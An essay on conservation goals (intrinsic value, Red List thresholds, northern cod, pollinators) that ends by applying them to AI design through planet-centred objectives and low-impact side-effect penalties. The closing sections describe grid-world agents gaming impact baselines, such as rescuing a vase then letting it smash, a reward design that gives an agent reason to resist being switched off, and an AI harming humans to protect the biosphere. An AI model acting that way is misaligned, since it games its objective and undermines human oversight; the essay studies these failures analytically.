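Conservationists also try to hold to an objective that other people profit from ignoring, and many deny that it should be human-centred. They think a species or a forest is worth keeping whether or not anyone gains from it. Philosophers call this intrinsic value, as opposed to instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else. *Intrinsic Value in Nature* illustrates the difference with a biologist named Pister, who worked to save desert fishes such as the pupfish. When people asked him what good a pupfish was, he replied, "What good are you?" Pupfish can live in water several times saltier than the sea, so their kidneys might hold clues for treating human kidney disease, but Pister thought people had a duty to save the fish even if that research led nowhere.

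### The last man

The best-known argument for intrinsic value comes from Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*. In The Ethics Centre's version, *Thought experiment the last man on earth*, one person remains alive and humanity will certainly die with him. He spends his remaining time painlessly and efficiently killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. Most people feel he is doing something wrong.

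McShane, in *Environmental Ethics*, explains why a human-centred theory has trouble condemning the last man for destroying nature. If nature has value only because it serves human interests, it has none once there are no humans left to serve, so destroying it is not wrong. Anyone who condemns the last man has to find another source of value. The same problem affects the choice of end-state, because a strictly human-centred objective ranks a forested planet without people no higher than a bare rock without people.

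Some philosophers reply that morality concerns only human beings by definition. Routley and Routley answer in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that a definition can't settle a substantive question, and that people don't ordinarily use words like "value" so narrowly.

Two other replies are better. The man may wrong the animals that can feel by cutting short lives that were going well. That would explain why killing the deer and the whales is wrong without giving any value to species, forests or microbes. Or he may simply have a bad character, like someone who burns a painting that nobody else will ever see. Removing the man from the story tests both explanations. Suppose he dies peacefully, and centuries later an asteroid sterilises a planet where only plants are left. Nobody has behaved badly and nothing has suffered. People who still think it would have been better for the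 plants to survive seem to believe in intrinsic value, though the intuition is probably weaker here.

In *The Last Man*, Lamb tries to determine what the example does and does not show. One limit is clear from the set-up, in which the killing benefits nobody. The example therefore gives no guidance on how much living people should give up for a forest they would like to farm.

### Soulé's postulates

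Intrinsic value became part of a science in the 1980s. Soulé (1985), in *What Is Conservation Biology?*, describes conservation biology as a crisis discipline, related to ecology as surgery is to physiology, because its practitioners have to act before they know all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* reports that many people have likened it to medicine, which also rests on an ethical goal. Soulé lists four value statements:

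- A diversity of organisms is good, so the untimely extinction of populations and species is bad.
- Ecological complexity is good.
- Evolution is good, so people should perhaps let it continue in as many undisturbed habitats as possible.
- The diversity of life has intrinsic value, whatever its use to people.

He considers the last one the most fundamental, and admits that nobody can test or prove that diversity is good. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh quotes Arne Naess, the founder of deep ecology, who wrote that the discipline uses such values as axioms.

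Soulé objects to the extinctions that people cause, which happen much faster than natural ones. New species make up for natural extinctions over long periods, and he regards those extinctions as neutral or good. He also doesn't want managers to maximise the number of species in each place. Many warm cities now have more plant families and tree species than the habitats they replaced, but the same roses and bougainvilleas grow in Sydney, Athens and Miami. A manager who pursued a high local count could therefore make the world as a whole more uniform, which is a familiar problem with optimising a proxy.

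### Two defences of human-centred conservation

The philosopher Bryan Norton argued in 1984 that conservationists don't need to claim that nature has intrinsic value. He distinguished felt preferences, which are what people happen to want, from considered preferences, which they would have after careful reflection on a defensible view of the world. Strong anthropocentrism counts only felt preferences. Norton's weak anthropocentrism counts both, along with the ideals that shape people's reflection, so it can favour keeping a marsh even when a town wants a car park there. He also thought that contact with nature changes what people want. A child who spends a summer watching herons may grow up caring less about shopping. If the town drains the marsh, later children lose the chance both to form better preferences and to satisfy the ones they have.

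This position is attractive because it gives grounds for condemning a great deal of destruction without having to explain how anything could have value with nobody there to value it. These grounds arguably extend to the last man, who betrays an ideal that reflective people would hold. The position's weakness is that somebody has to work out what people would want after reflection, and the example of the grass-counting mathematician suggests that they might want something nobody expects.

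The ecologists Peter Kareiva and Michelle Marvier made a more practical case in a 2012 article that rewrote Soulé's postulates. They argued that no untouched nature remains, that conservation lasts only if people support it, and that conservationists should therefore pursue human well-being alongside biodiversity and work with companies. They also insisted that conservation must not violate human rights, since governments have often evicted people to create parks. Their argument about public support is the strongest, because a reserve that its neighbours resent needs permanent guards, while a town that gets clean water from a forest has a reason to defend it. Someone who believes nature has intrinsic value can accept all this, because it is mainly a claim about what works.

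### How to make a conservation goal definite

"Protect nature" is as vague as "benefit humanity" until someone specifies what to keep, what condition to compare it with (the reference state), and when it counts as lost.

For a single species the first choice is fairly easy, and Soulé gives rough thresholds for the last. Below about 10 to 30 individuals, a population is much more likely to die out through bad luck in births and deaths. Below an effective size of 50 to 100, inbreeding does lasting damage. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation equally fast, and it is usually well below the head count. By the standard formula, a population of effective size N keeps a share 1 − 1/(2N) of its variation each generation. Soulé gives the example goal of keeping 90% of the original variation for 200 years. This requires an effective size of about 38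 for an animal with 25-year generations, 95 for one with ten-year generations, and 475 for one with two-year generations.

Ecosystems are harder to assess because they have no obvious edges and don't die at a definite moment. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adopted the Red List of Ecosystems in 2014 as a method for assessing them. Assessors first describe an ecosystem by its characteristic species, its physical setting, the processes that sustain it and the area it covers. They then specify what would count as collapse, meaning that the ecosystem has lost its defining features everywhere and no longer supports its characteristic native species. They then apply five criteria, and the worst result determines the ecosystem's status. The table gives the main thresholds for the most serious category short of collapse.

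| Criterion | What assessors measure | Critically Endangered if |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shrinking area | At least 80% lost over 50 years, or 90% since about 1750 |
| B | Small area under threat | Range of 2,000 square kilometres or less, with continuing decline or a similar threat |
| C | Damage to the physical environment | At least 80% severity across at least 80% of the area over 50 years |
| D | Disruption of living processes | Same thresholds as C |
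| E | Risk of collapse in a model | At least 50% within 50 years |

Severity in C and D is the distance the ecosystem has moved towards collapse:

severity = (reference level − present level) / (reference level − collapse level).

Suppose a lake now holds 400 tonnes of native fish and the decline affects all of it. Its status depends heavily on the other two numbers.

| Tonnes 50 years ago | Tonnes at collapse | Severity | Status |
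|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 86% | Critically Endangered |
| 1,000 | 200 | 75% | Endangered |
| 1,000 | 0 | 60% | Endangered |
| 500 | 200 | 33% | Vulnerable |

If an early survey missed half of the 1,000 fish in the lake, the assessors may use 500 as the starting figure, and the lake will look much safer than it is. The choice of unit also matters. If farmers clear one of ten equal valleys of forest, the forest has lost 10% of its area, a loss that barely affects the assessment. But if the assessors treat each valley as a separate ecosystem, one of the ten has collapsed.

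A collapsed ecosystem can still contain life. The Red List's developers gave the Aral Sea in Central Asia as an example of collapse. The Soviet Union diverted the sea's rivers to irrigate cotton. The sea shrank and became so salty that most of its native fish disappeared, but some organisms still live in what remains.

### The loss of the natural end-state

Ecologists once thought nature had an end-state that people only had to respect. The American botanist Frederic Clements argued in 1916 that vegetation on bare or damaged ground passes through a series of stages, called succession, until it reaches a stable climax community that the climate determines. He compared the process to the growth of an organism. If he had been right, conservationists could have worked out their goal for a place from its climate.

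Several kinds of evidence counted against Clements. Henry Gleason replied that each plant species grows wherever it can arrive and survive, so a community is partly a coincidence. In the 1950s, Robert Whittaker surveyed mountain slopes and found that tree species mostly appeared and disappeared individually as altitude and moisture changed, rather than together in blocks as Clements's theory suggested. Pollen from old lake mud later showed that trees had spread at different speeds and along different routes after the last ice age, so many familiar forests are combinations only a few thousand years old. Fires and storms often return before a climax can develop, and some communities depend on these disturbances. One place can also have more than one stable condition, as with the farmland lake described earlier, which can be clear or murky under the same weather.

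Through succession, an abandoned field in a wet temperate country will usually turn into woodland. But ecologists no longer expect a single permanent endpoint, so somebody has to choose the reference state. Any date used to define that state is open to challenge. The Red List uses 1750 as a rough start for industrial damage, but by then people had been burning, grazing and hunting in most of the world's ecosystems for thousands of years.

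Relying on memory makes it harder to choose a baseline for conservation. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of researchers tends to take the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. If stocks fall by 20% in each generation, only about 41% of the fish are left after four generations (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), but no generation has seen more than a 20% decline.

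Some places cannot be returned to their earlier ecological state. Ecologists use the term "novel ecosystem" for a lasting combination of species that has not existed before, such as a forest of introduced trees on an abandoned plantation. Restoring the original ecosystem might mean removing trees that native birds now nest in. Some ecologists would manage such places for their current ecological functions, but critics worry that the idea gives developers an excuse.

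Another response is to value processes more than any particular state. McFarland (2023), in *Ecocentrism is Underspecified*, starts from ecocentrism, the view that wild nature as a whole has intrinsic worth, and finds that it doesn't settle how much people should intervene. Karim Jebari and Anders Sandberg have argued that ecocentrists should support industrial civilisation because only it could prolong life on Earth as the Sun grows brighter, by moving the planet or shading it. Joe Gray, also an ecocentrist, wants people to maintain hay meadows and coppiced woods for the species that live there. McFarland accepts that the bare definition of ecocentrism permits both positions, but she rejects Jebari and Sandberg's as morally repugnant because she thinks such engineering would destroy the wildness it was meant to save.

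McFarland proposes respect for evolution itself, along with feelings such as wonder and humility that incline people to leave it alone. This removes the need for a historical reference state, but it permits a very wide range of outcomes, including a poisoned lake, since bacteria evolve there too. She doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and concedes that her account is ultimately subjective.

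### How many bees farmers need

Kareiva and Marvier's approach works best if the species people need are also the species at risk. The largest test of this concerns bees. In *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation*, Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015) combined 90 studies of 1,394 fields on five continents, covering 20 crops that need bees for a full harvest. Researchers had recorded 73,649 wild bees of 785 species visiting the flowers.

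Kleijn and colleagues credited wild bees with an average of $3,251 a hectare, compared with $2,913 for managed honey bees. To calculate the figure for wild bees, they multiplied each crop's price by its yield, by the share of the yield that would be lost without pollinators, and by the share of visits that wild bees made. For example, if a crop is worth $10,000 a hectare, would lose 65% of its yield without pollinators, and gets half its visits from wild bees, the wild bees are credited with $3,250. The loss if wild bees vanished might be smaller, because honey bees could make some of the missing visits.

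The 785 species were about an eighth of those known from the regions in the study. Almost 80% of all visits came from the 2% of known species that each made at least 5% of the visits in at least one study. In Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which have official lists of threatened bees, an average of 44% of species were threatened, but threatened species made up only 0.3% of the bees on crops. The main crop visitors also coped well with intensive farming. Measures such as planting wildflowers roughly tripled their numbers, so a farmer who wants pollination can get it without doing anything for rare bees.

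Counting visits is a reasonable method. In four crops where researchers also counted the pollen that bees left on flowers, visits correlated closely with total pollination (0.87 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). Kleijn and colleagues accept the usual objection, that rare bees provide insurance in case the common ones fail, for bees that can use crops. But many rare species feed on other plants and would not help a farmer in any conditions. Some threatened bees, though, were once widespread on farmland and pollinated crops there, and they are no longer useful to farmers partly because farming made them rare.

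A later study by some of the same researchers makes the service argument look stronger. In *Species turnover promotes the importance of bee diversity for crop pollination* (2018), Winfree, Reilly and colleagues asked how many bee species were needed to pollinate every farm adequately. They netted bees on 48 watermelon, blueberry and cranberry fields in the eastern United States and counted the pollen grains that different bees delivered. A single field needed about 5.5 species to reach half the average level of pollination. Reaching that level in all 48 fields took 55 species, because different bees pollinated the crops in different places. Reaching three quarters of the average in every field took 79, most of the species the researchers saw.

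The studies differ mainly in what they count. In a hypothetical group of ten equal-sized farms, one common bee makes 90% of the visits on nine farms and never reaches the tenth, where five rare species do all the pollinating. The common bee makes 81% of all visits, so it is nearly sufficient by Kleijn's measure, but the tenth farmer would lose the whole crop without the rare species. Winfree and colleagues' standard is better for anyone who cares about each farmer, and it protects many more bees. But even that standard covers only bees that help pollinate crops. According to *The value of pollinator species diversity* (Kremen, 2018), an estimated 12% of the world's 20,000 bee species contribute to crop pollination. Conservationists need a different reason to protect the other 17,600 or so, and Kleijn and colleagues say that moral arguments remain essential.

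### The collapse of northern cod

The northern cod of Newfoundland and Labrador were useful to people, but human interests did not protect them. They supported one of the world's largest fisheries, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977 and set quotas by a rule meant to be more cautious than taking the maximum yield. The stock partly recovered in the 1980s and then crashed. In 1992 the government imposed a moratorium, which lasted until 2024.

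The quotas depended on accurate estimates of how many fish there were. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, report that in spring 1987 the rule gave a projected catch of 266,000 tonnes for 1988. By the autumn of 1988 it was clear that scientists had overestimated the stock. Such errors make a cautious rule unsafe, because a quota meant to take 20% of the fish takes 40% if there are only half as many as the managers believe. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, add that optimistic forecasts encouraged the industry to build more fishing capacity than the stock could support.

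The scientists then advised a quota of about 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government set it at 235,000, largely to protect jobs. The goal of conserving the cod was not durable, because concern about one year's wages outweighed it even though people in Newfoundland had the strongest interest in the cod's future.

The reason the estimates were wrong is less clear. A popular explanation is that scientists trusted the catch rates of commercial boats, which can stay high while a stock shrinks because crews go where the remaining fish gather. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* re-examines this explanation and warns that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data.

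Scientists also disagree about what killed the fish. *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman) rules out a shortage of young fish in the six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993, which leaves higher death rates. The study would almost certainly have detected a 20% fall in the number of young fish, and it found none. Early analyses blamed natural causes, but *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?* (Myers and Cadigan, 1994) points out that they assumed survey errors for fish of different ages in the same year were independent. One bad survey could miss fish of every age at once and make it look as though the missed fish had died.

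In the government's current model, natural deaths still account for much of the loss. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality peaked around 1992–94, when it was high enough to leave only about 8% of older fish alive after a year, even without fishing. It links high mortality to shortages of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, and attributes the wider ecosystem collapse to extreme cold as well as overfishing. The northern cod case is therefore good evidence that a yield target is dangerous when estimates are poor, but weaker evidence that the target caused the whole collapse.

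### Whether the cod have recovered

Fisheries and Oceans Canada now places northern cod in its "Healthy Zone". It estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, or 2.3 times the limit below which it considers the stock critical. Fishing removes only about 4% of older fish a year. ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* describes northern cod as the world's largest spawning stock of cod. Recovery is far from widespread, however. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates that the cod stock in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence is at 30% of its limit, and it has been in the critical zone since 1990.

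The good news depends partly on the reference state. The critical limit is 40% of the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch, and the healthy zone begins at 80% of it. Scientists have revised that stock size downwards as their estimates of growth, survival and other factors changed, which lowered both thresholds. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that this has improved the stock's apparent status more than the quantity of fish justifies. Oceana Canada objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) that the department considered the same amount of fish critically depleted only a few years ago.

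Oceana Canada goes too far in denying that the improvement reflects a meaningful increase in cod. In the department's latest model, the spawning stock rose from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 in 2026, and the margins of error for those years don't overlap. But the model is uncertain, as its developers left out all tagging data since 2020 because it conflicted with the surveys and catches, and they don't yet know why. The department also estimates a 53% chance of a decline by 2029 if the authorised catch is doubled, compared with 21% if there is no fishing.

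### Norton's convergence hypothesis

In 1991 Norton proposed the convergence hypothesis, which is that people who consider the full range of human values into the indefinite future will support the same policies as people who hold a coherent belief in nature's intrinsic value. If he is right, the choice between the two kinds of goal hardly matters.

The case of cod partly supports his view. In 1989, someone who wanted future generations to have cod to eat and someone who valued the fish for their own sake would both have cut the quota sharply. They might disagree now about how many fish are enough. If cod behaved like the fish stock in the opening example, where the catch was largest at half the natural stock, the "healthy" zone would begin at 40% of natural abundance. That may be enough for a fishery but not for someone who values a wild ocean.

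But a goal that is not human-centred can also require less than a human-centred one. Someone who cares only that the species survives, and accepts Soulé's thresholds, might be content with a few thousand cod, whereas the fishery's critical limit is about 240,000 tonnes. Whether the goal is to keep the species or to keep an abundant population matters more here than whether the cod are valued intrinsically or instrumentally.

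Slow-growing animals are a harder case because, as the mathematician Colin Clark argued in 1973, it can be profitable to exterminate them. Suppose the whales in an ocean would sell for $100 million and their numbers can grow by at most 3% a year. Whalers who take only the growth earn $3 million a year, but if they kill every whale and invest the money at 5%, they earn $5 million a year. Norton can reply that profit is only one human value and that future people would want whales. This reply is reasonable for whales but less convincing for a bee that visits no crop and that hardly anyone can identify.

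He could still say that reflective people would want the bee to exist. Kleijn and colleagues compare the moral case for such species to the case for preserving historical buildings and art, and a weak anthropocentrist could easily accept that comparison. This saves the hypothesis, but if any wish to keep a species counts as a human interest, the two sides can hardly disagree, and the hypothesis predicts little until we know people's considered preferences. Convergence is most credible for things that people use heavily and might use up. For the rest, policy will depend on how broadly people interpret their own interests.

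### Determinacy, limits and durability

Intrinsic value alone does little to determine the end-state, since it allows Jebari, Sandberg, Gray and McFarland to recommend quite different futures. A goal based on the Red List is much more determinate because its assessors have chosen a unit, a reference state and a threshold. Fishery managers can make their human-centred goal just as exact by making similar choices.

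Conservation goals have a clearer advantage in limiting losses, because many of them, such as keeping an ecosystem above the point of collapse, are already limits. Canada's cod policy now has a limit too, but it depends on the most productive stock size, so it could fall with the cod population if the sea became permanently worse for cod. A limit tied to historical abundance would not change, though managers might find it impossible to meet. A Red List category is only an assessment of risk and obliges nobody to act.

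Neither goals based on usefulness to humans nor goals based on intrinsic value reliably last. Protection that depends on usefulness can lapse when a substitute appears, and honey bees already earn farmers almost as much as wild bees do. A belief in intrinsic value doesn't lapse for that reason, but it gives few people a financial motive to defend wild bees. Soulé expected nearly all conservation programmes to need continuing human effort for the foreseeable future, because reserves are usually too small to maintain large carnivores and because poachers and introduced species get in.

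### What these goals leave open

Soulé asked what rules should apply when two species have conflicting interests, but left the question for later. Conservationists now face it in the forests of the American Pacific Northwest, where barred owls from the east are displacing the threatened northern spotted owl. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Both species are native to North America, and the claim that species have intrinsic value applies equally to both. The plan makes sense if the aim is to keep as many species as possible, since barred owls are common and will survive the cull, but less sense if the aim is to leave natural processes alone. However, people may have helped barred owls spread west by planting trees on the Great Plains.

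The plan also creates a conflict between protecting a species and protecting individual animals. Soulé holds that conservation protects natural processes, not the welfare of individuals, and that evolution could not proceed without hunger, disease and predation. Rescuing an abandoned fledgling does nothing for the species, unless so few birds are left that each one matters. He wants conservation and animal welfare to remain politically separate. Animal advocates object that only individual animals can suffer, not species. A conservation goal, like a human-centred one, can therefore be fully met in a world that contains an enormous amount of pain.

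It is equally unclear what place humans would have. McFarland writes that the human population would ideally be much smaller, so that most land could be wild while people still had room for more than the essentials. She bases her argument partly on an analogy with human dignity, and nothing she writes suggests that she would accept cruelty as a way to reduce the population. But a ranking of outcomes that counted only ecosystems would give no reason to prefer a gradual fall in births to a famine. Kareiva and Marvier's rule against violating human rights excludes the famine. A conservationist who values nature for its own sake can adopt the same rule, but only as a separate commitment.

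## Conservation-type goals applied to AI

People who want AI to follow conservation-type goals mean three different things. Some want it to serve rivers, animals and the climate as well as people. Others want it to do its job while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Still others hope that a superintelligence would look after humans much as people look after pandas. For example, if a salmon river had an old dam, AI that served the planet might recommend removing it, low-impact AI would leave it standing, and AI that conserved humans would disregard the salmon unless people needed them.

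### AI that serves the planet as well as people

*AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a position paper for a machine-learning conference, argues that developers judge AI on too small a scale. It cites surveys in which only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life, ecosystems or environmental sustainability.

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of extra use offsetting an efficiency gain. Automation cuts a car's emissions in use by about 21% on average, but it also makes travel easier, and estimates of how much further households would drive range from 2% to 47%. If emissions per mile fall by 21%, total emissions rise once people drive more than about 27% further (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27). Most of the reduction would therefore remain at the lowest estimate, but total emissions would rise at the highest. Once manufacturing, extra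 driving and new infrastructure are included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than comparable cars with drivers.

Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to map the whole system their AI will affect before they build it, compare using the AI with doing without it, and withdraw it if its wider effects turn out to be bad. She also claims that where causes are tangled and people disagree about goals, AI optimised for a narrow objective is more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. Others can test this claim, but she reports no test of it.

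The car example doesn't depend on nature having value of its own. A hotter climate harms people, so a human-centred regulator could demand the same accounting. Pérez-Ortiz replies that people who treat environmental damage only as a sign of later harm to humans may notice it too late. This is plausible for slow losses, but it supports better measurement, which someone with purely human aims could accept. She goes beyond those aims by extending moral concern to ecosystems and other species.

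O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, are more definite about where AI development should stop. They want AI to "satisfice", which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. They take the thresholds from Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram with two rings. The inner ring marks what people need, such as health and education. The outer ring marks the planetary boundaries, estimated safe limits for nine processes such as climate change and freshwater use. Humanity has already crossed seven of the nine. O'Neill and colleagues would keep AI between the rings partly through physical caps, such as limits on data centres' energy use.

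This does better than "benefit humanity" on determinacy and limits, though the space between the rings could be empty. If feeding everyone took 60 units of fertiliser and rivers could tolerate only 50, no acceptable state would exist until somebody relaxed a threshold or found a way to grow more food with less fertiliser. O'Neill and colleagues think people can meet everyone's needs within the boundaries, but only with large changes to the economy. They expect companies competing for profit to resist such limits, so they propose turning AI laboratories into non-profits or creating an international one. Whether the caps last therefore depends on a political change that they do nothing to bring about.

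The Doughnut can also serve a purely human-centred aim. O'Neill and colleagues offer it as a way to apply an "Earth alignment principle", which promotes planetary stability and stewardship "for the benefit of humankind". A goal of protecting the planet can therefore be based only on human gains and losses.

### Who speaks for a river

Developers commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Beyond Human Values*, Morris and Peng propose adding "Earth feedback" from five sources: the planetary boundaries, computer models of the Earth, Indigenous ecological knowledge, databases of products' environmental impacts, and live sensors. A factory manager who asked such a system to maximise quarterly profit would see several options, each with its effects on carbon, water and wildlife. The manager would be better informed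 but could still choose the most damaging option. Morris and Peng concede that their proposal doesn't resolve conflicts between human welfare and ecosystems, and that combining carbon, extinctions and fresh water into one training signal requires value judgements.

A reader of the essay asked whether the Earth wants to stay the same or to change, and in what way. Sensors can measure a river's temperature, but somebody has to decide which temperature is good for the river, and trout and carp need different temperatures.

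Morris and Peng compare how the law has handled this problem before. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave two representatives the authority to speak for it in hearings and lawsuits. A port that obtained consent to dredge in 2025 had to take the river's legal standing into account, though the work went ahead. Also in 2017, an Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna to be legal persons and appointed serving officials as their guardians. They came from the administrations that had failed to control the rivers' pollution, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling four months later. In Ecuador, whose constitution lets anyone bring a claim on nature's behalf, courts upheld nine of at least twelve such claims between 2008 and 2016.

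Independent guardians with legal powers evidently make a difference. They settle who decides for the river, but what counts as good for it still depends on their judgement. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, an anonymous conference submission, notes that human representatives may have interests of their own and suggests that a language model could speak for ecosystems instead. The same difficulty would then arise with whoever trains the model. Morris and Peng point out that the text these models learn from mostly treats animals as commodities and ecosystems as services to people.

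### When the planet's interests conflict with people's

*AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* tries to show that the conflict is only apparent. It starts from the rule that AI should not harm humans, adds the premise that harming the biosphere harms humans, and concludes that AI should not harm the biosphere. The premise is true of the oxygen supply and the water cycle, but not of many smaller parts of nature, such as a rare bee that pollinates no crops, and people would be better off without the Guinea worm. The argument therefore protects only the parts of nature that people depend on, even though its conclusion does not mention humans.

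The submission also considers giving the biosphere its own moral rights, and admits that an AI might then kill humans for destroying it. It replies that humans are part of the biosphere, so these rights would protect them too. This is not very reassuring, because the biosphere can survive the loss of a species, as it survived the loss of the dodo. The submission suggests measuring harm by a fall in the number of living beings that natural systems can support, and a planet without cities and farms might score very well on that measure. Like other conservation goals, a planet-centred objective needs a separate rule against harming people.

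Pérez-Ortiz describes smaller conflicts that already occur in reserves where AI analyses camera images and plans patrols to catch poachers. The cameras also record local people, some of whom hunt to eat, and more forceful patrols can turn villagers against the reserve. Poachers adapt or become more violent, which seems to justify more force. A manager who counted only poaching incidents might see success for several years while the reserve lost the local support it needed to survive.

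### AI that changes as little as possible

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposed that designers make a powerful AI affect the world very little, instead of listing everything it must protect. Many goals that would otherwise be dangerous would then be safe. Such an objective does not require anyone to know what is good for a natural system such as a river. The designers would still have to define "little" and get useful work out of the AI.

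Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several definitions at DeepMind. Their experiments are now history, since they ran on grids of a few squares, but they show clearly how a sensible definition can go wrong. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(present state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state that counts as undisturbed, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets how heavily that disturbance is penalised. The researchers' preferred d, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. If the agent could have reached all 100 possible states from the baseline and can now reach only 80, d is 0.2. A simpler measure was based only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline, so one broken vase counted for as much as a hundred. Agents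 using this measure pushed a box into a corner, where they could never retrieve it, instead of taking a slightly longer route.

The obvious baseline is the starting state, meaning the world when the agent was switched on. In one test, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the dish off the belt. Once the diner has eaten, the world can never return to its starting state, so this baseline counts the meal as damage. An agent using relative reachability with this baseline removed the sushi, so the diner could not eat it.

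An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had never done anything. The diner would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every step it stays whole counts as a disturbance, for which the agent loses 1 point. If the episode lasts 20 steps, an agent that rescues the vase at once and leaves it alone scores 50 − 20 = 30. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after five steps of disturbance in all, it scores 45. The agent therefore scores highest by saving the vase, collecting the reward and then letting the vase smash. Some of the agents in the experiments did this.

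The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent loses 1 point once for rescuing the vase, so it scores 49 if it stops there and 48 if it also puts the vase back.

| Baseline | Undisturbed state | Sushi on its way to a diner | Vase about to smash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Agent takes it away | Agent saves it |
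| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves it alone | Agent saves it, then lets it smash |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Agent leaves it alone | Agent saves it |

The stepwise version needs an addition to handle delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore had the agent predict what would happen if it did nothing more, with and without its last action. They used a perfect simulator for this, which nobody has for the real world.

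### Baselines and reference states

Researchers soon found cases that the stepwise baseline handles badly. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The agent receives the stepwise penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no incentive to close it. Closing the door would be a good kind of offsetting, which means cancelling the effects of one's own actions. Offsetting can also be bad, as when an agent rescues a vase and then undoes the rescue. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests rewarding the agent for every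 moment the vase is whole, to discourage it from breaking the vase. Lindner and colleagues object that this continuing reward gives the agent a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Conservationists face much the same choice when they pick a reference state for a damaged place. Picking a fixed date resembles using the starting-state baseline. A manager who tried to keep a meadow as it was in 1900 would have to stop trees from spreading, just as the agent stopped the diner from eating. Restoring a marsh to what it would have been without people uses an inaction baseline, which requires a history that nobody can observe. An inaction baseline could also lead to perverse results. If visitors rescued a rare bird from an island just before a volcano erupted, the bird's survival would count as a departure from nature.

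The stepwise baseline resembles the shifting baseline that Pauly described among fisheries scientists, because in both cases the damaged state becomes the new standard. The comparison is not exact, since the agent is penalised for each loss when it happens, whereas the scientists overlook the earlier losses. Restoration is a form of offsetting, so a baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes the incentive to restore. An agent that drained a marsh by mistake would be penalised once and then have no reason to flood it again. If its penalty counted changes of every kind, it would even be penalised for flooding the marsh.

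Doing nothing is not always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a motorway, where inaction means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier noted that if inaction is the baseline, an agent driving on a winding road is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed had the agent done nothing. Designers could use "stay in lane" as the baseline instead, but they would have to find a new safe default for each kind of task. Ecologists face the same problem with hay meadows that are destroyed without yearly mowing.

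### How far low impact limits losses

Impact penalties reduce an agent's reward for causing damage, but they don't forbid it. Krakovna and colleagues chose this deliberately, since an agent that may never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. With relative reachability, the penalty is a measure of impact, d, multiplied by a weight, β. Because d never exceeds 1, an agent under the stepwise baseline can lose at most β points for a single action. If β is 10, a task worth 50 points outweighs the penalty for any damage that one action can do. If β is 1,000, an action that closes off 6% of states loses the agent 60 points, so it may never make the omelette. Someone has to choose β, and the right value depends on how bad the damage is.

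The measure of distance can't determine which effects are bad, because a large change can be harmless and a small one terrible. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent whose every movement alters the weather slightly. If it predicts these effects accurately and the penalty weight β is high, it does nothing. If its designers lower β until it will move, it may no longer avoid causing a hurricane. They conclude that designers still need some account of which effects are bad. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, calls the approach promising in the medium term but reports that researchers have trouble even defining low impact.

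The penalty also applies to one agent at a time, so it might not prevent damage that many agents cause together. If a thousand boats fished a sea until its stock collapsed, each boat's penalty would be tiny, because the sea would be almost the same if that boat alone had stayed in harbour. A cap on the total catch would prevent the collapse.

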